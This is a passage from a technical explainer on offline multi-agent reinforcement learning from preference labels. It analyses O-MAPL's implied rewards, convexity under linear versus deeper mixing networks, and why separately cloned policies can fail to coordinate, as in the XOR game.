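Suppose a new label prefers (A, A) to (B, B). The model already assigned this preference a probability of 0.82, so the label raises the global Q of (A, A) in proportion to the remaining 0.18, ignoring φ. With equal weights, q₁(A) and q₂(A) rise by the same amount, even if only one agent's choice mattered to the judge. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, q₁(A) would rise four times as much as q₂(A). Only comparisons that involve (A, B) or (B, A) can show whose choice mattered.

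In this example we could do without Q and fit the policy's own probabilities to the labels. V is the same for both joint actions and cancels, so the difference between their Q-values equals the difference between their values of log(π/μ). Hejna and Sadigh show that in such one-step problems their method becomes Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Over several steps the segments pass through different states, so the V terms generally don't cancel.

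### Is there really no reward model?

O-MAPL still has a reward, which can be calculated from Q and V. "No reward model" means that O-MAPL doesn't first train a separate network to predict rewards and then keep that network fixed while the policies train.

Hejna and Sadigh's convergence theorem shows that omitting the separate reward model changes little in principle. If Q is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and the penalty covers all of them, their method finds the best policy for the reward function that minimises the preference loss plus the penalty. A two-phase method with the same penalty would fit the same reward function and, with a perfect policy learner, reach the same policy.

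This weakens Bui and colleagues' objection that the two phases don't match. O-MAPL's formula does include the next state, but it still produces a reward that has to fit the same labels. If the owner rates a clip lower because of a collision just after it ends, the implied reward for the approach falls, just as it would in a separate reward model. Any advantage of the one-phase method must come from how real networks learn from limited data.

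Hejna and Sadigh tested this for single agents with the human labels from *Preference Transformer*. They also trained their own plain reward network, tuning it carefully and using the same technique of cutting random pieces out of the labelled segments. The scores below are averages of their published results over eight datasets.

| Method | Mean score | Average standard deviation between runs | Network parameters |
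|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 81.5 | 11.0 | not reported |
| Plain reward network, tuned | 83.7 | 8.2 | 348,426 |
| Preference Transformer | 79.2 | 9.1 | 2,942,218 |
| IPL | 79.2 | 4.8 | 278,537 |

IPL gave steadier results with fewer parameters, but its average score was no better. The tuned reward network did clearly better on two datasets and about the same on most of the others. These results don't support Bui and colleagues' claim that training on Q "has been shown to outperform training in the reward space".

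Hejna and Sadigh also varied the number of computer-generated labels on five robot-arm tasks. With 500 comparisons, the reward network averaged 44.0 and IPL 40.7. With 4,000, IPL was slightly ahead, at 62.6 against 60.3. These results don't show an advantage for IPL when labels are scarce, which is when an advantage would help most.

The main acknowledged weakness of this approach is that the implied reward keeps changing during training. If Q is 5 and the discounted value of the next state rises from 2 to 3, the implied reward, which is the difference between the two, drops from 3 to 2 without any new label. These changes made learning less stable on some datasets. They also mean that the owner can learn little from an implied reward until Q and V have settled.

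### Learning from wins and losses during play

In September 2025 the same three researchers published an online version called IMAP, in *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It is for tasks in which the team gets a single reward at the end of each episode, such as +1 for winning a battle and −1 for losing it. IMAP turns these rewards into comparisons:

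1. The team plays a batch of episodes with its current policies.
2. The algorithm draws pairs of episodes and marks the one with the higher final reward as better. It skips ties.
3. It updates the Q-functions, the mixing network and the V-functions as in O-MAPL.
4. It calculates implied rewards for every step and trains the policies on them. Then the team plays again.

Skipping ties leaves a weak team with few comparisons. If the team wins 2% of its battles, only about 4% of random pairs contain a win and a loss, and a team that never wins produces no comparisons. In another version, a small language model, Qwen-4B, compares summaries of two battles. It can rank two defeats by the soldiers' remaining health, for instance, so a losing team still gets comparisons to learn from.

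The policies learn through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. To keep training stable, PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, here 20%. PPO calculates each action's advantage with the help of another network, the critic, which forecasts the return. For a single step, the team's global advantage is

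R + γV(s′) − V(s),

where R is the team's implied reward and V is now the critic's forecast. IMAP uses global advantages to train the critic. Each agent's policy learns from a local advantage,

rᵢ + (γ/wᵢ)(V(s′) − V(s)),

where rᵢ = qᵢ − γvᵢ is the agent's own implied reward. This is meant to give each agent credit for its own contribution, whereas ordinary multi-agent PPO trains all agents on the same global advantage.

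Despite its origins, IMAP is close to a two-phase method. It learns a reward, passes it to a standard policy learner with its own critic, and repeats, much as Christiano and colleagues did with a single agent. Unlike their reward, IMAP's takes the form Q − γV, which also gives each agent a separate reward.

The paper's claim that the weighted local advantages add up to the global one, apart from a constant, doesn't hold for the published formulas. Suppose two agents with weights of 1 have implied rewards of 0.3 and 0.2, the critic's forecast rises from 2 to 3, and γ is 1. The global advantage is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, but the local ones are 1.3 and 1.2, which add up to 2.5. Each local advantage includes the whole change in the forecast, so the sum counts that change once per agent.

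The local advantages may still be useful for training. An agent's local advantage leaves out its teammates' rewards at the same step, which does little harm because the teammates choose their actions independently. However, IMAP's full estimate also adds up later steps, where the teammates' rewards can depend on the agent's earlier actions. If one robot steps aside and its partner then turns the table, the first robot gets credit for helping only through the critic's forecast.

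### Which rewards can IMAP recover?

The paper also proves that, under ideal conditions, the implied reward approaches one whose discounted total over any episode equals the true reward's discounted total plus a constant. The constant is the same for every episode, so that reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

The theorem needs three main conditions:

- The judge makes random errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes.
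- The data contain every possible pair of episodes, and the number of labels for each pair grows without limit.
- The Q- and V-functions are flexible enough to represent a correct reward.

IMAP's labelling rule breaks the error condition because it always marks the episode with the higher reward as the better one. Labels without errors show only how the episodes rank. Returns of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same labels as returns of 0, 1 and 10, but they can call for different policies. A team might have to choose between a certain return of 1 and an even chance of the lowest or highest return. The two options are equally good with the first set of returns, but the gamble is much better with the second. When the only outcomes are winning and losing, the learned reward must give every win a higher total than every loss to match the labels, but it can still give some wins higher totals than others.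 The team might then give up some wins to get more of those with higher totals.

The data condition can't be met even for small tasks, because five agents with ten actions each can produce 10⁵⁰ different sequences of joint actions in ten steps. Linear mixing can also violate the flexibility condition. In IMAP's formulas the weights don't depend on the actions, so the team's reward is a weighted sum of the agents' separate rewards. Such a sum can't represent a task in which lifting helps only if both robots lift.

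The proof also leaves out the term φ, although IMAP includes such a term in training. More data doesn't reduce its effect, because the algorithm adds it for every comparison. If a judge prefers one single-step segment to another 82% of the time, the best fit with O-MAPL's version of φ predicts only 60%, however many labels there are. For segments of 25 steps, it predicts 79%, because many small differences in reward add up.

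Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only the team's total for a whole episode. IMAP trains each agent on its own implied reward, and the theorem does not show that these rewards divide the credit correctly.

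## When is the learning problem convex?

To train a neural network, an algorithm usually calculates the slope of the loss, changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Whether this finds the lowest point depends on the shape of the loss.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with the bowl-shaped x². A quick test is that its value halfway between two inputs can't be higher than the average of its values at those inputs. A concave function is a convex one turned upside down, so its halfway value can't be lower than that average. If small steps no longer improve a convex loss, it has reached its lowest value. On a loss that isn't convex, training can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest, though networks often train well anyway. Convexity doesn't prevent overfitting, because the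 best fit to a few noisy labels may predict new ones badly.

O-MAPL maximises the log-probability of the labels, which should therefore be concave, and minimises the extreme-V loss, which should be convex. Bui and colleagues state two propositions:

- With linear mixing, the preference objective is concave in the local Q-values and concave in the mixing weights, and the extreme-V loss is convex in the local V-values.
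- With a mixing network of two or more layers, the preference objective is no longer concave in either, and the extreme-V loss is no longer convex.

They conclude that linear mixing "guarantees unique convergence (theoretically)" and makes training stable in practice.

### Why linear mixing works

When the V-functions and the mixing weights are fixed, raising a local Q-value by 1 raises the global Q by that agent's weight, whatever the starting point. The implied reward is therefore linear in the local Q-values, and so are its total over a segment and the difference D between two segments' totals.

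The log-probability of a label is log σ(D) = −log(1 + exp(−D)), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. It is concave in D. For example, raising D from 0 to 1 increases it from −0.69 to −0.31, but raising D from 1 to 2 increases it only to −0.13. Because D changes linearly with the local Q-values, log σ(D) is also concave in the local Q-values. The sum over many labels is concave too, and it stays concave when the concave term φ is added.

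The same argument applies to the mixing weights if the local values stay fixed. For the extreme-V loss, z = (Q − V)/β is linear in the local V-values and exp(z) − z − 1 is convex in z, so the loss is convex in the local V-values.

### Where the guarantee stops

The first gap is that O-MAPL changes the local Q-values and the mixing weights in the same step, while the proposition covers each only with the other fixed. Take one agent, one-step segments and D = wq:

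| Weight w | Local value q | wq | log σ(wq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 1 (halfway) | −1 (halfway) | −1 | −1.31 |

The value at the midpoint is lower than at both endpoints, which is impossible for a concave function. All the weights in this example are zero or above, so O-MAPL's rule against negative weights does not rule it out.

Concavity in Q also depends on keeping V fixed, although the final V has to be the log-sum-exp of Q. If V changes with Q, the objective isn't concave, even with a single agent and no mixing. Suppose two one-step segments have the same Q. The run ends after the preferred segment, while the other leads to a situation with two equally common joint actions. If these actions have Q-values of 2 and −2, then V is 1.33 for β = 1. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the losing segment's implied reward by 1.19, and the label's log-probability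 is −0.27. Swapping the 2 and the −2 gives the same result. Halfway between these two Q-functions, both actions have a Q of 0, so V is 0 and the log-probability is −0.69. A concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both ends.

O-MAPL avoids this by alternating between the two updates. Each update is then an easier problem, but solving one changes the other, and the propositions don't show that the alternation converges. Hejna and Sadigh's convergence theorem is some reassurance because it doesn't require concavity in Q, but it covers a single agent with a table of Q-values, whereas O-MAPL has local functions and trained weights.

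The optimum isn't unique either. If both weights are 1, we can add 5 to all of the first robot's local Q- and V-values and subtract 5 from all of the second's, and neither global function changes. With other weights, the mixing network's constant can offset the change. Doubling the weights and halving the local values also leaves the global functions unchanged. O-MAPL's policies train on the global values, so this doesn't harm them, but a high local value is no evidence that a robot contributed much.

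The largest gap between theory and practice comes from the neural networks. The propositions assume that training can set every Q-value freely, but training sets the parameters of a network that produces the Q-values. Even for a tiny network whose output is the product of two parameters, q = ab, convexity fails in the same way as it does for wq in the table. The mixing weights also come from a network, so the same objection applies to them.

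Before writing O-MAPL, Bui, Mai and Nguyen encountered a version of this problem in *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2024). They prove a similar concavity result there and note in the appendix that it fails if the agents' Q-functions share a network. According to a footnote, their implementation does share one. But a network's parameters break concavity even if each agent has its own network. If the agents instead shared one table of Q-values, the objective would still be concave, because requiring some entries to be equal is a linear restriction.

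The first proposition still shows that the comparison loss itself creates no false optima in the Q-values, so if training gets stuck, the cause must be the networks, the trained weights or the alternation with V.

### What a second layer changes

A two-layer mixing network forms several weighted sums of the local values, passes each through a nonlinear function called an activation, and combines the results with a second set of weights. ReLU, a common activation, replaces negative numbers with zero.

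One agent is enough to show what goes wrong. Let the global Q be 1, let β be 1, and let the mixing network compute max(v, 0). Apart from a constant, the extreme-V loss is then exp(1 − max(v, 0)) + max(v, 0):

| Local value v | Global V | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |

The loss isn't convex, because its value at v = 0 is higher than 2.36, the average of its values at −1 and 1. Training can also get stuck, because the loss is flat for every v below zero. An algorithm that starts at −1 has no slope to follow and never reaches the best value, 1.

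Bui and colleagues give a different counterexample. They call the activation a ReLU, but their formula is for ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative v into exp(v) − 1. With a global Q of 0, the loss is 1.69 at v = −4, 1.51 at −2 and 1 at 0. The middle value is above the average of the outer two, 1.34, so the loss is again not convex. Despite not being convex, this loss slopes down towards its minimum at 0 from every starting point, so training may be slow but can't get stuck.

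Their argument about the preference objective is weaker. They point out that a mixing network with convex activations makes one part of the objective convex, which they say "generally implies" that the whole isn't concave. This doesn't follow, because a convex part and a concave part can have a concave sum, as x² and −2x² do. Still, a simple example supports their conclusion. Let the preferred segment have a total of max(q, 0) and the other a total of 0. The label's log-probability is −0.69 at q = −2, −0.69 at q = 0 and −0.13 at q = 2. The value at q = 0 is below the average of the other two, −0.41, which is impossible for a concave function. Adding the term φ doesn't change this, because φ equals 0 at all three points.

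The second proposition is still too strong as worded. A second layer removes the guarantee of concavity, but some two-layer networks are still concave. A two-layer ReLU network is linear as long as all its weighted sums stay above zero, and in that range the objective is as concave as with linear mixing.

### Why other objectives allow deeper mixing

The same researchers have also proved convexity results for deeper mixing networks in two related methods. Both results use the rule that an increasing convex function of convex functions is convex. A mixing network with non-negative weights and activations such as ReLU or ELU is increasing and convex, however many layers it has.

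In the imitation method, the agents learn from recordings of experts and also collect new experience of their own. The method maximises the global Q of the experts' actions minus the global V of the situations that follow, with another V term for the starting situation. Q only ever appears with a plus sign, so it has to be concave, and V only with a minus sign, so it has to be convex. Each local V is a log-sum-exp of local Q-values, which is convex, and mixing keeps it convex. To make the global Q concave, Bui and colleagues reverse the signs before and after mixing:

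Q = −M(−q₁, …, −qₙ),

where M is the mixing network. If M is max(x, 0) with a single agent, this gives min(q, 0), which is concave.

*ComaDICE* (Bui, Nguyen and Mai, 2025) treats offline learning with observed rewards. Its method penalises the team for changing how often each combination of state and joint action occurs, not only for changing the action probabilities. The loss has two parts. The first is the global V at the start, which is convex in the local V-values. The second applies a convex, non-decreasing function to the global advantage, which is a mixture of the agents' differences between Q and V. With the local Q-functions fixed, the whole loss is then convex in the local V-values for a mixing network of any depth.

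| Method | Data | How the global values enter the objective | Mixing networks with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation method | Expert recordings and new experience | Q always raises it, V always lowers it | Any depth, with non-negative weights and convex activations |
| ComaDICE | Recordings with rewards | V and the advantage can only raise the loss | Any depth, with the same conditions |
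| O-MAPL | Comparisons | Q raises it for the preferred segment and lowers it for the other | Linear |

The trick with the signs doesn't carry over to comparisons because each one has a preferred segment and a rejected one. If O-MAPL used the concave mixing min(q, 0), the log-probability would be concave, as required, for an action in the preferred segment. For an action in the rejected segment, it would be log σ(−min(q, 0)), which is −0.13 at q = −2 and −0.69 at both 0 and 2, so the middle value is again too low for concavity. The same joint action can be in the preferred segment of one comparison and the rejected segment of the next, so the mixing would have to be both concave and convex, and only linear functions (with or without a constant) are both. The extreme-V loss causes the same difficulty because it rises whether V is too high or too low.

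The imitation paper also claims that its objective is strictly concave and therefore has a unique solution. The proof assumes that log-sum-exp is strictly convex, but log-sum-exp is linear when all its inputs shift together, since adding a constant to all of an agent's Q-values raises their log-sum-exp by the same constant. With linear mixing, these changes cancel in the objective because their coefficients sum to 1 − γ − (1 − γ) = 0. Many Q-functions are then equally good, as in O-MAPL.

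### Does convexity help in practice?

Bui and colleagues tested their imitation method with a convex activation, ELU, and two non-convex ones, tanh and sigmoid. The average win rates over their six SMACv2 tasks were 69% with ELU, 54% with tanh and 38% with sigmoid. They see this as evidence that convexity helps.

But the two non-convex activations, tanh and sigmoid, differ by 16 points, slightly more than the 15 points between tanh and ELU, so something other than convexity matters at least as much. Tanh and sigmoid both level off for large inputs, which makes it hard for the global value to keep rising when the local values do, whereas ELU keeps rising. A non-convex activation that keeps rising would make a fairer test of whether convexity matters.

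In the same experiments, a version that adds up the local values won 33% of battles on average, less than half the win rate of the two-layer ELU network. Both versions satisfy the conditions for concavity, so the advantage presumably comes from the network's greater flexibility. However, these agents could collect new experience during training, which an offline learner can't do.

### What linear mixing cannot represent

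If the weights and the constant don't depend on the actions, linear mixing gives each agent's choice a fixed effect on the global Q, whatever the others do. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, show with a small game how this can mislead a team. The first agent chooses between a safe situation, which always pays 7, and a risky one with these payoffs:

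| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 1 | 8 |

No sum of local values fits this table, because its diagonals have different totals, 8 and 2. If the recordings contain all four joint actions equally often, the best-fitting sum gives (B, B) a value of 6.5. The agents would still choose correctly in the risky situation, because 6.5 is the highest of the four estimates. But one step earlier, the first agent compares 6.5 with 7 and wrongly picks the safe situation. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, agents made this mistake with a plain sum and found the best outcome of 8 with a non-linear mixing network.

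O-MAPL can avoid this limit, at least in its published formulas, because its constant for Q can depend on the joint action and could make up the difference. The global Q would still be linear in the local Q-values, so the proposition would still hold. But a neural network computes the constant from all the observations and actions, and it can overfit a small dataset as easily as a two-layer mixing network can. This undermines one of the two reasons Bui and colleagues give for linear mixing.

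### Do deeper mixing networks overfit offline?

Their reason is that a two-layer mixing network "often causes over-fitting and poor performance" when data are limited, and they cite ComaDICE for this. In its main text, Bui and colleagues report that linear mixing was more stable and performed better than two layers, even though their convexity theorem covers both. So convexity can't explain the difference there. Overfitting could, but so could divergence, in which the estimated values grow without limit during training.

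Lee and colleagues trained Q-functions on expert recordings of a simulated robot controlled by two agents, using known rewards. The values settled with separate Q-functions or a plain sum of them. With a monotonic non-linear mixing network, the values diverged, growing exponentially, and the loss rose by several orders of magnitude.

The likely cause is that the learner fits each value to a target that contains its own estimate of the next value. If an error grows 5% each round, it is more than 17,000 times larger after 200 rounds. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, errors grow when γ times the size of the mixing network's slopes is above 1. That can't be the full explanation, because a plain sum of two agents' values has slopes of 1 and 1, with a combined size of 1.41. Under this condition, the plain sum would diverge for any γ above 0.71, but it was stable in their tests.

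To fix this, they divide the errors by the typical spread of the Q-values in each batch of data. If the values typically lie 100 away from their mean, an error of 20 counts as 0.2. Training treats the spread as a constant, so the division only multiplies the loss by a positive number. This doesn't change which values fit best, and it can't make a non-convex loss convex. Yet it stopped the growth, and the team reached about the level of the expert recordings, so non-linear mixing can evidently be stable without being convex.

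They then compared four designs: one central Q-function, non-linear mixing with the remedy, a plain sum, and separate Q-functions. They used four continuous-control tasks, three ways of learning values and two ways of training policies, with 16,384 training runs in total. Non-linear mixing came first or second in 17 of the 24 combinations, compared with about 12 expected by chance, which is a clear but not overwhelming advantage. The scores are also the best from a range of settings, which favours designs that do very well with the right setting. On the SMAC maps all four designs did about equally well, while on the two SMACv2 maps non-linear mixing did best.

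The test most relevant to O-MAPL uses OMIGA, which normally has learned linear mixing rather than a plain sum. When Lee and colleagues replaced this with their non-linear mixing on SMAC, OMIGA did about as well as before on good recordings and better on medium ones. This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that deeper mixing networks overfit offline.

It doesn't settle the question for comparisons, though. Lee and colleagues had a reward for every step, whereas Bui and colleagues had only 2,000 labelled pairs for each StarCraft task. Overfitting is much more plausible with so little information. Researchers could test for it by holding back some of the comparisons. A two-layer network that overfits would predict the training labels better than linear mixing does, but the held-back labels worse. If the network were diverging instead, its values would grow rapidly.

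The baselines in O-MAPL's main results include a plain sum but not a two-layer mixing network. A plain sum has no weights to train, so with V fixed its objective is concave in everything that the Q update changes, apart from the networks' parameters. That is a stronger guarantee than O-MAPL has. With rule-based labels, O-MAPL, which has more flexible mixing, won slightly more battles on average over the 19 StarCraft tasks than the plain-sum baseline did (35.1% against 32.5%).

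## Do the separate policies add up to the best joint policy?

O-MAPL's global Q and V describe an ideal joint policy, μ(a|s) · exp((Q − V)/β), but no central controller carries it out. Each agent follows its own policy. Bui and colleagues prove that these policies have global-local consistency, which should mean that they form an optimum for the team. They use the name for two different properties, and both differ from the condition behind VDN and QMIX:

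| Property | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Matching best actions (IGM) | The agents' individually best actions form the joint action with the highest global Q |
| Matching distributions | The product of the agents' policies gives every joint action the same probability as the ideal joint policy |
| Sharing an optimum | The agents' policies, each trained on its own objective, together maximise a joint training objective |

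None of these properties ensures that the team achieves the highest possible return. If the Q-function is wrong, agents that follow its best actions will jointly choose the wrong ones, and a joint training objective may reward something other than the team's return. Mu and colleagues show that local preferences agree with the team's goal if the team's reward never falls when a local reward rises, but agents with identical goals can still choose actions that clash.

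### Policies from local values

The simplest way to get separate policies is to apply the ideal formula to each agent's local values:

πᵢ(aᵢ|sᵢ) = μᵢ(aᵢ|sᵢ) · exp((wᵢqᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − wᵢvᵢ(sᵢ)) / β).

If the recorded agents acted independently and the mixing is linear, with weights that don't depend on the actions, the product of these formulas equals the ideal joint policy, up to a constant factor if Q and V have different mixing constants. Bui and colleagues point out that the individual formulas may not be valid policies, because each one's probabilities may not add up to 1. The extreme-V loss trains the global V, so it doesn't determine how V divides into local parts.

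In the earlier example with two agents, q₁(A) is 1, q₂(A) is 0.5, both values for B are 0, and V is 0.90. Any v₁ and v₂ that add up to 0.90 fit equally well, but they give different results:

| Local V-values | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: total | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = 0.62, v₂ = 0.28 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 1 |
| v₁ = 0.90, v₂ = 0 | 0.553 | 0.203 | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.500 | 1.324 |

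In the example, dividing each agent's numbers by their total restores the correct policies (0.553 / 0.756 = 0.731 and 0.824 / 1.324 = 0.622). Bui and colleagues object that this breaks the match with the ideal joint policy, but the two totals multiply to 1, so dividing by both leaves the product unchanged. Under the conditions above, the totals always multiply to 1 if V is the log-sum-exp of Q and both have the same mixing constant. If V hasn't converged yet, the formula for the joint policy doesn't add up to 1 either, and also has to be divided by its total.

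More seriously, the method needs linear mixing, because with a two-layer mixing network exp(Q/β) generally doesn't split into one factor per agent. It also needs the probabilities μᵢ, which the learner would have to estimate from the recordings.

### Weighted behaviour cloning

O-MAPL avoids both limits by imitating the recordings, with more weight on those that the global values favour. In principle, a central learner would look for the joint policy π that maximises the average, over the recorded steps, of

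exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β) · log π(a|s).

In the example, a recording of (A, A) gets about 4.5 times the weight of one of (B, B), because their Q-values differ by 1.5 and exp(1.5) is about 4.5. If π could be any joint policy, maximizing the weighted objective would give the ideal one. Agents that act separately need a product policy, so O-MAPL trains each agent separately, using the same weights but replacing log π(a|s) with log πᵢ(aᵢ|sᵢ).

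Bui and colleagues' consistency theorem says that the resulting policies also maximise the joint objective among product policies. The proof takes two lines:

1. The log of a product is a sum, so log π(a|s) = log π₁(a₁|s₁) + … + log πₙ(aₙ|sₙ), and the joint objective is the sum of the agents' separate objectives.
2. Each policy appears in only one term of that sum, so maximising every term separately maximises the whole.

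The second line assumes that the agents' policies share no parameters. Otherwise, improving one agent's term could worsen another's.

The proof holds for any non-negative weights and doesn't use linear mixing, convexity or the accuracy of Q. Bui and colleagues had already proved the same result for ComaDICE, whose weights come from a different formula. The theorem still holds if every weight is 1, which makes the method plain imitation of good and bad recordings alike, or if the weights come from a Q-function trained on random labels. The theorem therefore shows that the agents can divide the imitation among themselves, but not that the result is a good policy.

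Each agent's cloned policy chooses each action with the same overall probability as the ideal joint policy does for that agent. In the example, the ideal policy chooses (A, A) with probability 0.455 and (A, B) with probability 0.276, so agent 1 learns to choose A with probability 0.731. The product of the agents' policies matches the ideal joint policy only if the ideal policy is itself a product of individual policies.

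Limited observations can also keep the separate policies from matching the ideal joint policy. Suppose only the second robot's camera shows whether the door is open, and the ideal policy has the first robot push when the door is open and wait when it is closed. If the door was open in half the recordings, the first robot learns to push half the time, whether or not the door is open.

### Do the teammates' values matter?

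A further theorem in O-MAPL expresses the cloned policies in terms of the local values, assuming linear mixing and a product behaviour policy. Its formula multiplies the local formula by a correction η/Δ. The term η sums the corresponding factors for all the teammates over everything they might observe and do, and Δ makes the agent's probabilities add up to 1. According to Bui and colleagues, each policy therefore depends on the other agents' value functions, which helps to assign credit.

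But Δ is a sum over the agent's own actions, and η is a factor of every term in it. The two occurrences of η cancel, as do those of the local V-value, which leaves

πᵢ(aᵢ|sᵢ) = μᵢ(aᵢ|sᵢ) exp(wᵢqᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ)/β) / Σ μᵢ(a′|sᵢ) exp(wᵢqᵢ(sᵢ, a′)/β),

where the sum runs over the agent's own actions a′. This is the local formula divided by its total. So under the theorem's assumptions, weighted cloning produces the same policies as the method it was meant to improve on, and the teammates' values have no effect except through the earlier training of qᵢ and wᵢ.

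They can have an effect in the algorithm itself, because it doesn't satisfy those assumptions. The theorem treats the mixing weights and the constant as fixed, but O-MAPL's published formulas let those for Q vary with the joint action. Suppose two robots earn 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise, all local values are 0, and the constant supplies the 1. The theorem's formula would have each robot lift as often as it did in the recordings, say half the time. With β = 1, weighted cloning gives a recording 2.7 times as much weight if both robots lift, so each robot learns to lift 65% of the time. If a robot's partner had lifted in 90% of the recordings instead of half, that robot would learn to lift 72% of the time.

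This adjustment is sensible because lifting succeeds more often with a partner that lifts. However, the adjustment depends on what the partner did in the recordings, and the partner may behave differently after training.

### A game in which consistent agents fail

Suppose the two robots stand face to face at opposite ends of the table. To move it, one has to walk forwards (A) and the other backwards (B), and it doesn't matter which does which. The team earns 1 if the robots choose different actions and 0 otherwise. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this game, which it calls XOR, to show how offline methods for teams go wrong.

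Let the recordings contain all four joint actions equally often, and let Q be exactly right, so that the comparisons have taught the learner everything about the game:

| Joint action | Payoff | Ideal joint policy, β = 1 | Ideal joint policy, β = 0.1 | Cloned policies, any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (B, A) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (A, A) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
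| (B, B) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Success rate | | 73% | over 99.9% | 50% |

The ideal joint policy chooses (A, B) and (B, A) equally often, so each robot chooses A half the time. Weighted cloning reproduces these individual frequencies, but the robots choose independently, so they make the same choice and fail half the time. More data or a smaller β does not prevent this, even though a team that always plays (A, B) never fails.

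The consistency theorem still holds, because the 50/50 policies are the optimum of the cloning objective among product policies. If each robot instead chooses its own role in (A, B) 99% of the time, the team succeeds 98% of the time, but its cloning score is −4.6, compared with −1.4 for the 50/50 team. Its score is lower because (B, A) appears in a quarter of the recordings with a high weight, and this team makes (B, A) very improbable.

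With β = 0.1, the team that always plays (A, B) earns 1 minus a penalty of 0.14 for leaving the recorded behaviour, or 0.86, while the 50/50 team earns 0.5 with no penalty. The objective from which O-MAPL derives its ideal policy is therefore higher for the fixed pair, so the penalty does not cause the problem. Cloning and that objective have the same optimum when any joint policy is allowed, but not when the agents must act independently.

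Even perfect recordings don't prevent the failure. Matsunaga and colleagues point out that if the data consist only of (A, B) and (B, A), robots trained by imitation still each choose A or B with equal probability. Robots trained only on (A, B) would succeed every time, so adding an equal number of flawless (B, A) recordings halves the success rate.

The robots can fail every time if each takes its most probable action. Suppose the recordings contain (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A) equally often. With β = 1, each robot then learns to choose A with probability 0.58. If both always take the more probable action, they play (A, A), which fails.

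In real tasks, robots can often avoid such clashes. If the robot nearer the door always walks backwards, and both robots can see which one is nearer, each can work out its role from what it observes, and the recorded policy is a product of separate policies. Robots with a memory can also notice a clash and adjust at the next step. The danger is greatest when the roles are arbitrary, the robots can't see anything that distinguishes them, and a single clash does serious harm.

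### What linear mixing makes of the game

Linear mixing with fixed weights can't produce the exact Q assumed above, just as it couldn't represent the payoffs in Lee and colleagues' risky situation. It forces the two payoffs for matching actions to have the same total as the two for different actions, but here the totals are 0 and 2. With all four joint actions equally common, the best-fitting Q is 0.5 everywhere, so all the cloning weights are equal and the robots just imitate the recordings. Monotonic mixing of any depth also fails, as it did in the example where lifting alone tipped the table.

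If the recordings are incomplete, a sum of local values can match every recorded payoff and still be badly wrong about a missing joint action. With only (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A) in the data, the local values qᵢ(A) = 0 and qᵢ(B) = 1 reproduce all three payoffs exactly, but they also predict a payoff of 2 for (B, B), which actually pays 0. Each robot's local values favor B, and (B, B) also has the highest global Q, so the robots satisfy IGM but choose (B, B) and receive 0 every time. Matsunaga and colleagues describe this failure for methods based on IGM.

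O-MAPL's published version can represent the game's Q exactly, because its constant for Q can be 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they match. But the cloned robots failed half the time even with the exact Q. A deeper mixing network that got the values right would have the same problem.

### Recordings from several teams

The experiments with O-MAPL pool recordings from poor, medium and expert teams. Even if the agents in each team acted independently, the pooled behaviour policy isn't a product of individual policies. Suppose each robot in a poor team lifts 10% of the time and each robot in an expert team 90% of the time. In an equal mixture, each robot lifts half the time, but both lift in 41% of the recordings, whereas independent robots would do so in 25%. Pooling therefore violates the assumption behind the formula for the local policies. The consistency theorem still holds, since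 it makes no assumption about how the recordings arose.

Mixing recordings of good and bad teams does little harm to weighted cloning if Q is accurate. If the reward is 1 when both robots lift and 0 otherwise, a recording in which both lift has about 22,000 times the weight of one in which they don't, at β = 0.1, so both robots learn to lift almost every time.

Mixing teams that are equally good but follow different conventions is much worse, because their recordings should get equal weight. Comparisons can't help, since a judge has no reason to prefer one convention. Teams recorded at different stages of one training run may well share conventions, but separately trained teams might not.

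*Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (2025) shows how quickly this problem grows with the number of agents. If the recordings contain K ways of coordinating and each of n agents imitates its own part separately, the resulting joint policy spreads probability over Kⁿ combinations. With two conventions and ten agents, only two of the 1,024 combinations have everyone following the same convention, so agents choosing at random all agree about 0.2% of the time. According to the paper, interchangeable agents can cause the problem even when the data come from a single joint policy. Its method models the recorded agents one after another instead of assuming they acted independently.

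Lee and colleagues nevertheless found weighted cloning safer. In a large comparison of offline methods, they tested cloning weighted by each agent's local values against policies trained to maximise Q while staying near the recordings. The Q-maximising policies sometimes did very well on expert data but often did much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to small departures by single agents that produced unrecorded joint actions. They say cloning preserves coordination because it covers all the recorded behaviour. That same coverage destroys coordination in the matching game, but both can be true if the recordings in their benchmarks mostly follow one convention for each situation.

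### Updating one agent at a time

A cloned agent learns from recordings of partners it may never meet again. Matsunaga and colleagues' AlberDICE, from 2023, has each agent learn to act with its partners' current policies instead. It works with observed rewards and repeats these steps:

1. Choose one agent and hold the other agents' policies fixed.
2. Resample the recordings in favour of those in which the teammates acted as their current policies would.
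3. Find the chosen agent's best policy on these recordings, with a penalty like ComaDICE's for departing from the data.
4. Move on to the next agent.

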